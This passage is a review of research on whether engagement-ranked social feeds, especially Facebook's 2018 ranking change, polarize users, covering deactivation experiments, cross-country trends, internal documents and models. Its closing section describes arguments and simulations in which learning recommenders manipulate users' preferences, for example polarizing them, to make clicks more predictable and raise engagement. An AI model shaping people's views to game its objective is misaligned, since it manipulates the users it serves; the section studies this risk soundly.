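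The true effect on votes may be smaller. Leaving Facebook barely changed participants' opinions of Trump (−0.013 SD). Given how closely those opinions and votes are related, the researchers would have expected a shift of about 0.008 on the vote scale, less than a third of the 0.026 they found.

A shift in votes or opinions would not necessarily show up as polarization. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans. This would happen if both groups had moved slightly toward the Democrats' positions, leaving the average gap between the parties the same. Gauthier and colleagues found something similar on X in 2023, where the algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right without changing how they felt about the parties.

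Leaving either platform also made people less politically active, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It did not measurably change turnout or confidence in the election's legitimacy. But participants regained access to their accounts on November 4, so they could see the fraud claims that spread on Facebook after the vote.

### France and Bosnia and Herzegovina

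Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, repeated the experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. The polling firm IPSOS recruited 2,246 Facebook users, and the researchers randomly offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts until after the second round. Some of these people also received four messages with advice, including one on staying civil online.

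Leaving Facebook had essentially no effect on affective polarization toward parties, toward ideological groups, or between citizens with and without a North African or sub-Saharan African immigrant background. The advice made no difference to this. People who left were slightly happier and knew less about political news, as in the American studies.

The French experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers calculated that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, more than four times the estimates from the 2020 study. Compliance was also poor, or at least unclear. In the survey between the two rounds, only about 36 percent of those paid to leave said they had not checked their feed at all. IPSOS checked accounts and sent reminders but did not record how many people needed one. The researchers compared everyone by assigned group, which is the right way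 to avoid bias but dilutes any effect of actually leaving.

In a pooled analysis of these and earlier experiments, leaving Facebook lowered political knowledge by 0.09 SD and raised well-being by 0.05 SD on average, while the average effect on polarization was about zero. The effects on knowledge and well-being were consistent across countries. The polarization average is less informative because it combines hostility between parties in the United States and France with hostility between ethnic groups in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the effect was in the opposite direction.

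In July 2019, Nejla Asimovic and three colleagues randomly assigned 556 people to two groups and paid one group to deactivate Facebook for a week. The experiment ran during the week when Bosnians commemorate the genocide of more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The researchers expected leaving to improve attitudes toward other ethnic groups, but those who left had worse attitudes than those who stayed.

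The researchers suspect that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups express regret, while people who left spent the week talking about the war with family and neighbors from their own group. In *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, a statement from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Asimovic said that leaving is not a solution where people have few chances for positive contact with the other group offline. The sample was small and the week unusual, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result shows that what people do instead of using social media matters as much as giving it up.

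*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a much larger planned experiment on the effects of cutting social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants expected across 23 countries. The researchers will measure attitudes toward other groups, exposure to hostility online, news knowledge and well-being, and test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. Their pilots covered 894 people in three countries. In June 2026, CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* page still described the full study as a plan.

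### Why leaving a platform does not isolate its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking along with posts from friends and local groups, ads, arguments in the comments and their own posting. If leaving changes an attitude, any of these could be responsible. If it doesn't, the ranking might still polarize people while something else on the platform has the opposite effect. The effect of leaving the platform is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of its ranking.

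The chronological feed tested in 2020 cut time on Facebook by about 21 percent. If affective polarization falls in proportion to time spent, the estimate from leaving Facebook implies that this cut would lower polarization by only 0.006 SD, far too little for the chronological feed experiment to detect. Any larger effect of that feed would have had to come from the content it showed.

Comparing the effects of leaving a ranked platform with those of leaving one that has no ranked feed would be more informative. WhatsApp could serve as the unranked platform because information there spreads through chats between people and groups. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes three coordinated experiments, in Brazil, India and South Africa, that paid people either to avoid images and videos on WhatsApp or to limit their use of it. Any comparison would still have to account for the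 other differences between WhatsApp and Facebook.

People who left Facebook in 2020 spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. Together these replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent in the Facebook app. Among people who left Instagram, other apps replaced over half of the time the control group spent there. Many participants who gave up one engagement-ranked feed were therefore reading more of another, which would shrink the measured effect of ranking.

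Like the experiments that altered individual feeds, these studies do not show what would happen if everybody's use changed at once. Felton (2026), writing about harms to teenagers, calls it a local intervention when one person quits while their friends stay, and calls mass adoption a global one. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying whole groups of friends to leave together. That would capture the effect of conversations between friends, but not the influence of social media on journalists and politicians.

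These studies also depend on people who are willing to leave. Of the 673,388 Facebook users who clicked on the 2020 invitation, about 8 percent agreed to take part and deactivate if asked. People who felt they could not go six weeks without Facebook probably declined, and the platform may affect them differently.

### Could small effects build up?

Allcott and colleagues conclude that if Facebook polarizes people, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to accumulate. If every five weeks on Facebook added 0.031 SD to a user's affective polarization and none of it faded, a year would add about 0.32 SD, or 15 times the actual yearly trend in the United States. Either most of the effect fades, or it levels off with continued use. Still, an effect too small to detect in five weeks could add up to much of the trend over 20 years.

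Long-run data can capture such slow effects, as well as social media's influence on politicians and the press. The drawback is that people and countries were not randomly assigned to use social media.

### Polarization by age

*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that older Americans, who were slower to adopt social media, polarized faster than young adults. If social media were the main cause of polarization, they should have polarized more slowly. The study combined eight measures, including how often people split their votes between parties and how consistent their policy opinions were, into one index. The index rose about twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, and seven of the eight measures showed the same pattern.

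The same economists report in a 2017 summary for the Cato Institute that the index rose 28 percent over 20 years. In 2016, people over 65 used social media at about a third of the rate of young adults. If social media use were the only cause and affected everyone equally, the older group should have polarized a third as fast as the younger one. It polarized twice as fast, so if social media were the only cause, its effect on an older user would have to be about six times its effect on a younger one. The result was similar when the researchers took education and race into account in predicting who had internet access.

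This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that social media polarizes people mainly through its direct effect on users, but weaker evidence against other versions. Facebook may affect older people more strongly, or young users may influence their parents. The economists also point out that polarized young people might push politicians and news outlets toward more extreme positions, which would then affect people who never go online. They think these indirect effects would need to be very large for the internet to be the main cause. The data end in 2016, before most of the experiments took place.

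### Polarization by country

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro also compared countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), using 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies. For each country they fitted a straight line through the thermometer gaps, or the nearest equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the slopes in points per decade. The starting year varies by country from 1967 to 1993.

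| Country | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

The first column gives reason to doubt that the internet is to blame, because people went online in all 12 countries and polarization fell in half of them. The economists also compared each country's trend in polarization with its trend in the share of people getting news online, and found no significant relationship.

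The second column, however, shows that polarization rose after 2000 in every country except Britain and Germany. In the United States it rose by 9.3 points per decade, more than three times the rate before 2000 (2.8). That timing is consistent with a role for the internet, but also with other explanations. Most of the figures are very uncertain. Only the rise in the United States and the fall in Germany after 2000 are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates for Japan, Sweden and Switzerland rest on three surveys each.

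The American figures also affect how large the experimental results look. Stray and colleagues report a narrowing of 1.5 degrees, which offsets about two and a half years of the trend at the 0.6 degrees a year they use. The fitted line rises at a similar rate, 0.56 degrees a year, but the gap itself grew from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, or 0.69 a year. At the rate since 2000, 0.93 a year, the narrowing offsets only about a year and a half.

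Comparing 12 countries cannot separate the effects of social media from those of other changes, such as in inequality, immigration and television. Rich countries adopted social media at about the same time, which leaves little variation in timing to compare. The surveys also asked different questions in different countries and years.

Of the factors the economists tested, polarization among politicians was the most closely related to polarization among voters, and the only one whose relationship was significant at the 5 percent level. This relationship could include some of social media's influence. Politicians in the United States were moving apart long before Facebook, but they may now take harder positions partly because such posts do well in ranked feeds.

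## Changes made to a whole platform at once

If politicians take harder positions because such posts do well in ranked feeds, voters who have never opened Facebook hear those positions too. An experiment on individual users cannot detect this, because people with the altered feed and people with the usual one hear the same politicians. Evidence on whether changes in individuals lead to a change in society has to come from times when a platform changed its ranking for everybody. The best-documented case is Facebook's move in January 2018 to a ranking built around "meaningful social interactions".

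### What a small experiment leaves out

When an experiment gives a calmer feed to one user in a thousand, that user's friends keep the old feed, and newspapers and candidates have no reason to adapt to so few readers.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Assume that the calmer feed lowers a user's affective polarization by 0.03 SD, about what the six-month trial on Facebook, X and Reddit found, and that people pick up half of any average change among their friends. If everyone gets the new feed, the friends' polarization also falls by 0.03 SD, which lowers the user's by another 0.015. The friends' polarization then falls further for the same reason, and the sum 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.0075 + … comes to 0.06 SD. Finally, assume that publishers and politicians post fewer attacks once attacks stop bringing them extra engagement, and that this lowers everyone's polarization by a further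 0.04 SD. Friends' influence doubles that to 0.08 SD, for a total drop of 0.14 SD.

| Who has the calmer feed | Who else responds | Fall in polarization (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| One user in a thousand | Nobody | 0.03 SD |
| Everyone | Friends | 0.06 SD |
| Everyone | Friends, publishers and politicians | 0.14 SD |

The general formula is

platform-wide effect = (direct effect + publishers' effect) ÷ (1 − share picked up from friends)

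which gives (0.03 + 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.14 SD. On a thermometer gap with an SD of 25 degrees, that is 3.5 degrees, or about six years of the American trend. The trial on one user in a thousand would find 0.03 SD whether or not any of these assumptions about friends and publishers were true.

Either spillover could be zero. There would be none through friends if people got their view of the other party from television and family, or if people with calmer feeds posted just as they did before. There would be none through publishers if Facebook sent them too little traffic for them to tailor their articles to it.

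The spillovers could also raise polarization. Demoting hostile posts might drive the angriest users to a platform where nobody contradicts them, or candidates might campaign against the demotion as censorship. If these reactions raised polarization by 0.04 SD instead of lowering it, the total in the example would be a rise of 0.02 SD, even though everyone in the trial had become slightly friendlier.

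Stray and colleagues expect the spillovers to be helpful. They cite experiments in which people who became less polarized went on to like and share less polarizing content, which could affect their friends. They think the response of publishers and politicians could matter even more.

Similarly, a short trial can't show how much an effect builds up over time. Suppose that a feed adds 0.03 SD of polarization every three months and that some of the earlier effect fades. If half fades each quarter, the total levels off at 0.06 SD. If only a tenth fades, it reaches 0.10 SD after a year and 0.26 SD after five. A three-month trial would find 0.03 SD in both cases. As with the results from leaving Facebook, the actual rise in American polarization limits how much can build up. If only a tenth faded each quarter, the implied rise would be more than twice the actual one.

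Stray and colleagues suspect that their six-month trial was long enough to measure the settled effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That experience mostly concerns how people use a platform, though, and their feelings about a political party may take longer to settle.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

Friends may also change what they post because of the reactions they get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When users got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the same conclusion.

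Users also matched the tone of the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes had less effect on whether someone expressed it. The researchers interpret this as people following a norm they can already see, and so learning less from feedback.

The researchers did not vary the ranking, but their result suggests that a ranking that shows outraged posts to more people could encourage users to write more of them, because those posts would earn more likes. Trials that alter participants' own feeds do not measure this effect, because participants' posts still appear in friends' unaltered feeds and earn the same likes as before.

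### The points system Facebook adopted in 2018

Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would change its ranking to favor posts that led to back-and-forth discussion, put friends and family ahead of public content, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. It would also keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

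Internal documents leaked in 2021 described a second motive. According to the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The documents also listed the points the company used to measure success: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare.

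With these points, the friend's holiday photo from the earlier example, which has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.40. The stranger's post about immigration, with chances of 4 and 3 percent, scores 0.94 because it is more likely to get a comment. Facebook limited this effect by multiplying the points for interactions between people who weren't friends by 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.3, the immigration post scores 0.28 and ranks below the photo, but at 0.5 it scores 0.47 and still ranks first.

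Public posts could also earn points in a way that weakened the safeguard. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, quotes an internal document on how Facebook handled posts from newspapers and politicians. The ranking predicted whether a user would reshare such a post and how much the user's friends would then react, comment and pass it on. Employees called this "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). The ranking gave no value to whether the user would like the post, so a post that friends would argue about had an advantage over one that the user would only read and enjoy.

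The best-known part of the formula is the weight on the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. One employee had warned that this could produce more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

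A Cato Institute commentary objected that Facebook gave the same weight to "love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. The objection fairly corrects the headline, but people presumably give most of their "love" to posts about weddings and babies, so the totals are weak evidence of which political posts outranked others. Arguments also produce comments, which had six times the weight of an emoji.

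By Facebook's own measures, the change partly succeeded. Time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers also wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new points rewarded.

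### How publishers and parties responded

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

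Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried not to use them, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions toward what did well on the platform.

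This is the most direct evidence that a ranking formula changes what politicians say, but it comes from the politicians themselves. A party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame Facebook, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior. The report also dates from the month before the European Parliament elections, when parties attack each other more anyway. On the other hand, parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and they were describing their own conduct unfavorably to a company that could have checked their posts.

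Divisive publishers did not always gain traffic. In the first half of 2018, Breitbart, a hard-right news site, lost 46 percent of its traffic compared with the previous six months, while BuzzFeed lost 13 percent and ABC News 12 percent. Facebook had cut the space for publishers in general. An outlet that lost readers overall could still find that its angriest posts lost the fewest, which would be reason enough to write more of them.

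Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) summarizes a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found more engagement with articles on divisive topics a year after the change. The increase is consistent with the complaints, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the ranking change or a year of divisive news caused it.

Publishers can also respond to a ranking by improving what they post. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its feed to show people more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examined how German newspapers reacted, using each newspaper's print edition to estimate what it would have posted otherwise. The newspapers posted about 30 percent more news on substantive political issues and covered a wider range of parties, and the concentration of viewpoints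 within an outlet fell by about half a standard deviation. The print comparison makes this stronger evidence than the parties' complaints, and the results suggest that whether publishers' posts get better or worse depends on what the ranking rewards.

### Taking the weights away again

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. In April 2019, one suggested slowing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. The team later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for the tests.

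The team then proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, briefed Mark Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning if it did much damage to the measure that the team blamed for the problem. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

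Responding to the investigation, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, and it answers the charge that Facebook started the trend, but not the narrower charge that the 2018 change made posts angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that point, saying that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content and that Facebook had come to think the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

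Iyer and Schroeder write that Facebook eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares on the ranking of all posts, after finding that removing some engagement incentives led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation and violent or graphic content.

Meta's experiment with a chronological feed, one source of the null results on individual users, began in September 2020, several months after Facebook had removed downstream MSI from the ranking of civic posts. The experiment therefore compared chronological order with a ranked feed that had already lost one of its most criticized parts.

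Facebook's internal tests, like the academic ones, could not show how political parties would adapt to a change in ranking. A leaked plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test of three ways to reduce inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence: limiting how fast posts could spread by resharing, limiting how far they could spread, and removing predicted downstream shares from the ranking. Each would apply to about 1 percent of users, with another 1 percent as a control group. Such a test can show which measure removes the most inflammatory posts from a feed, but no party in those countries would rewrite its posts for 1 percent of its audience.

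Changes made to a whole platform do affect what people see. According to notes on snurb.info from a 2026 conference talk, in the third quarter of 2020 Facebook began penalizing links shared by strongly partisan audiences. Quality news sources gained considerably while the penalty lasted, and the earlier pattern returned when Facebook withdrew it. Users' click rates stayed broadly flat over the six years studied, which suggests that the ranking changed but users' tastes did not.

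### A model of the loop between ranking and behavior

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple model of how a ranking and its users influence each other, then tested it on people. Each reader and each article has one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Readers arrive one at a time, see ten articles in order of popularity, click on one, and may then "highlight" it, meaning like or share it. Three assumptions describe what readers do:

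- Readers are more likely to click on articles near the top of the list.
- Readers prefer articles that match their own politics.
- Readers with extreme views highlight more often than other readers.

The ranking has two settings. The first, η (eta), is the extra popularity an article gains from a highlight, so a plain click adds 1 point and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η. The second, λ (lambda), is the degree of personalization. Left, center and right readers each have their own list, and a click from another group adds only 1 − λ times the usual points. Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ = 0, and only clicks from a group's own readers count toward its list when λ = 1.

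Suppose a platform gives an article one point per click and η points per highlight. If 100 centrists click on a centrist article and 35 highlight it, while 100 extreme readers click on an extreme article and 50 highlight it, the articles tie at 100 points when η = 0. When η = 100, the extreme article has 5,100 points and the centrist one has 3,600. The extreme article then moves up the list, where more moderate readers click on it. This can happen without anyone changing their opinion or the software using any information about politics.

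To check the assumptions, the researchers showed 432 Americans lists of articles in random order. Each list covered a single event, and every article was marked with its political leaning. An article was 1.09 times as likely to be clicked as an otherwise equal one placed one position lower, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. Readers clicked on articles matching their own position more often than chance would predict, and centrists did so the most. After clicking, about half of the readers at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of the others.

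In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' clicks. The researchers compared a neutral ranking (η = 0, λ = 0) with one that rewarded highlights heavily and fully separated the groups (η = 100, λ = 1), running each three times on each of four topics. Under the second ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less on centrist ones. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 to 3.9 in the list for left-leaning readers and to 5.5 in the list for right-leaning readers.

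The rise in extreme reading was not significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right readers did not grow for gender policy. The clicks were not independent, because each one affected what the next person saw. Three lists per topic and ranking were also too few to test whole lists against each other. The researchers found the same pattern of significance when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

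Because the experiment changed both settings at once, it cannot show which one caused the effect. In the researchers' simulations, personalization affected both measures more than rewarding highlights did. If that holds outside the simulations, lowering the weight on comments and shares would remove only part of the problem, since the separate lists would remain.

The experiment was very different from scrolling through Facebook. Participants had to pick one article from a list with political labels, and they said whether they would share it without having to do so in front of friends. The experiment also measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe.

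Much depends on the assumption that extreme readers engage more. Germano and colleagues, whose theoretical model is the basis for this one, also worked out what happens if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Rewarding highlights then pushes accurate items up the list, much as travelers' reviews help people find a good hotel. The same formula could therefore work well for recipes and badly for immigration. (Their model finds that rewarding highlights increases misinformation when extreme readers highlight more, but it also assumes that the truth lies near the middle of what people believe, so extreme articles are inaccurate by definition.)

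Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each like or share, to make it less profitable to weight highlights heavily. Neither model includes publishers who write for the ranking or users who learn from likes to post more outrage, and both behaviors would probably strengthen the loop.

### Whether people's politics changed after 2018

Germano and colleagues also looked for effects of the 2018 change on political attitudes. In Italy, they used Ipsos polls from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. If the two groups' attitudes would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change in the internet-reliant group after January 2018 is the effect of the new ranking. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

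Before the change, 36 percent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate center. Afterward, that share rose by about five percentage points more among internet users than among others. Affective polarization also rose more among internet users, by about 0.12 SD, with an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.22. The paper's text gives 0.9 SD, which does not match its estimates. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2018, and the gap in political position became significant only from the third month after the change. If the effect is real, this delay would help explain why short trials find little effect.

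The main problem is that Italy held a general election on March 4, 2018, soon before the gap between the groups opened, and parties that campaigned heavily online did well. Germano and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they left out January to March, but the remaining data still include the election's aftermath. Relying on the internet for political opinions is also only a rough proxy for using Facebook. And if moderate people stopped relying on the internet that spring, perhaps because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the remaining internet users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

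The American data avoid some of these problems. The Pew Research Center asked people which platforms they used, so Germano and colleagues could compare Facebook users with users of other social media. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative, 19 percent at first, rose four to seven percentage points more among Facebook users. However, the data come from only six surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, and one of the four versions of the estimate is not significant even at the 10 percent level. The surveys also did not measure affective polarization.

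The Italian estimate for affective polarization is more than four times the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues measured in individual users, as expected if spillovers were large. But its interval includes effects smaller than 0.027 SD, so large spillovers are not established. The method also subtracts anything that reached both groups. If Italian parties became nastier on television as well as on Facebook, both groups would have heard it, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

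The change in people's behavior on Facebook is better documented. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) used Meta's records of how often five political groups of users saw and shared news links from 2017 to 2019. Shaw measured homophily, here meaning how much more likely a shared link is to appear in the feeds of people with similar politics than in those of people with different politics. Homophily rose by 117 percent when Facebook introduced the new ranking. People also became more likely to reshare news that matched their politics when they saw it, and engagement shifted from more reliable mainstream outlets to less reliable ones.

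Shaw estimates that each 1 percent rise in homophily increased the preference for resharing like-minded news by 0.44 percent and the divisiveness of the average shared article by only 0.05 percent. A 117 percent rise in homophily would therefore increase the preference by roughly 40 to 50 percent and the divisiveness by roughly 4 to 6 percent. A language-processing model produced the divisiveness scores, and Shaw treats them with more caution than the other results.

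Shaw's explanation does not require anyone's opinions to change. If the ranking shows posts mostly to those who agree with them, people can share partisan news with less risk of embarrassment and a better chance of approval. Facebook could then become much more partisan while surveys of its users showed no change, which would fit both the null results of 2020 and the complaints from parties. It would also mean that politicians who judge voters by their reactions on Facebook overestimate how partisan the public is.

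*Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of exposure over many years. It uses a dispute between Facebook and Google over sharing user data during Facebook's early expansion, which left lasting differences between American counties in how strongly online friendships connect similar people. The researchers conclude that these networks of similar people have undermined social cohesion in local communities. Their comparison concerns whom people were connected to, and it cannot separate the effect of those connections from the effect of the order in which Facebook later showed posts.

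## Whether the engagement objective predicted the effects

Some AI safety researchers expected engagement ranking to polarize people before anyone had run these experiments. They reasoned that a system that maximizes some quantity will raise it by whatever means it can find, including ones its designers never thought of, so if engagement is a poor measure of what people value, a powerful enough recommender will do harm. They make the same argument about AI systems in general, and feeds are one of the few cases where people can compare the forecast with what happened.

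### Russell's argument about predictable users

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who published it in a 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and repeated it to the US Senate in July 2023. In the written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), the argument has roughly four steps:

1. Platforms train recommenders to maximize clicks or other engagement.
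2. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing what the user likes so that the next click is easier to predict.
3. Over a long period, changing the user pays better, so the recommender learns to do that.
4. People with extreme views are more predictable than moderates, so users drift toward the extremes.

Nobody has to intend this, and the software needs no information about politics.

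Most critics of engagement ranking say that it shows people the angry posts they already react to. Russell claims that it changes people so that they react more reliably. Sorting posts by predicted reactions is enough to produce the first effect, but a system can learn to produce the second only if it accounts for how today's posts affect tomorrow's clicks.

Russell based the claim about changing users on theory and simulations, and the claim about extreme users on common sense. He told the senators that the platforms' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible. Two days later, *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers from Meta's 2020 project. Those experiments tested whether a different feed changes attitudes, not whether Facebook's ranking had learned to change them.

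A real feed may have difficulty gaining clicks by changing its users. Showing them what they already like brings clicks at once, whereas seven weeks of X's algorithm changed only a few users' opinions. A system would have to detect the extra clicks from such a slow change among all the other things that affect clicks.

The idea that extreme users are more predictable is also uncertain. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, centrists kept more closely than extreme readers to articles that matched their own position. A formula that rewards sharing could still favor extreme readers because they are more active.

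### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Three groups of researchers have built small simulated environments to test when a learning system will change its users if it can. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience, for example by driving away the people who are hardest to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the system does not learn to act on it.

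In the researchers' simplest tests, systems given ordinary short-sighted training did not exploit the incentive. The researchers then trained many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to have made their own surroundings easier scored higher, so the population learned to exploit the incentive even though each copy's training looked no further than the current step. Short-sighted systems sometimes exploited the incentive without this selection too. Q-learning, a standard training method, did so in three of five runs when set to count only immediate rewards.

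The researchers repeated the comparison on a simulated news site. Selection among copies made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60 percent accurate, which fits the worry that more capable systems cause more of this change. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that seeing an article always increased interest in similar ones. The simulation therefore shows that selection can speed up such a shift, but not whether real readers would shift at all.

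*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that maximizes engagement over a sequence of ten choices. The second used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The simulated users behaved more predictably if they held certain preferences, and their preferences drifted toward whatever the feed made convenient. The table shows how the content users chose scored under three different sets of preferences.

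| Preferences used to score the content | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, so it would rank best of the three on that measure alone, but its content had no value by users' original preferences. The recommender in the last column was trained to count the other two scores as well. It got about 30 percent less engagement than the long-run recommender, but users' preferences stayed much closer to what they would have been without a recommender. This training penalty would also discourage a feed from introducing someone to music they come to love.

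The recommender that maximized immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. So a feed can change people's preferences even when it optimizes only for immediate engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and that real users are more complicated.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the simulation closest to political feeds. The system recommends 30 articles to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side.

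Suppose that seven right-wing articles raise this user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40 to 60 percent (a made-up increase). On average, the seven articles bring 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing articles after them bring 13.8, or 14.5 in total. Showing 30 left-wing articles instead would bring 12. The system learned this kind of strategy. It first identified which side a user was on, then showed mostly articles from the other side, and spent the second half of the session on the user's own side. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, what they liked.

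Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits it if its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarizing strategy, even though it got only about as many clicks as a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with the most-clicked one.

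The result depends on the assumption that opposing articles harden people's views, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from Bail and colleagues' Twitter bot experiment. Levy's Facebook experiment suggested otherwise. If Levy's result is typical, showing people opposing articles first would not bring the system extra clicks later.

### No deployed feed has been shown to do this

Nobody has demonstrated that a real feed learned to make its users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation is less informative about how tampering would look in a real system. The necessary components exist, since YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

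A convincing test would randomly assign users either to a recommender that maximizes long-run engagement or to one that optimizes only for the next reaction. Researchers would check whether the long-run system shows people posts they are likely to skip now because those posts make them more likely to engage with later ones. Only a platform could run such a test or let others run it.

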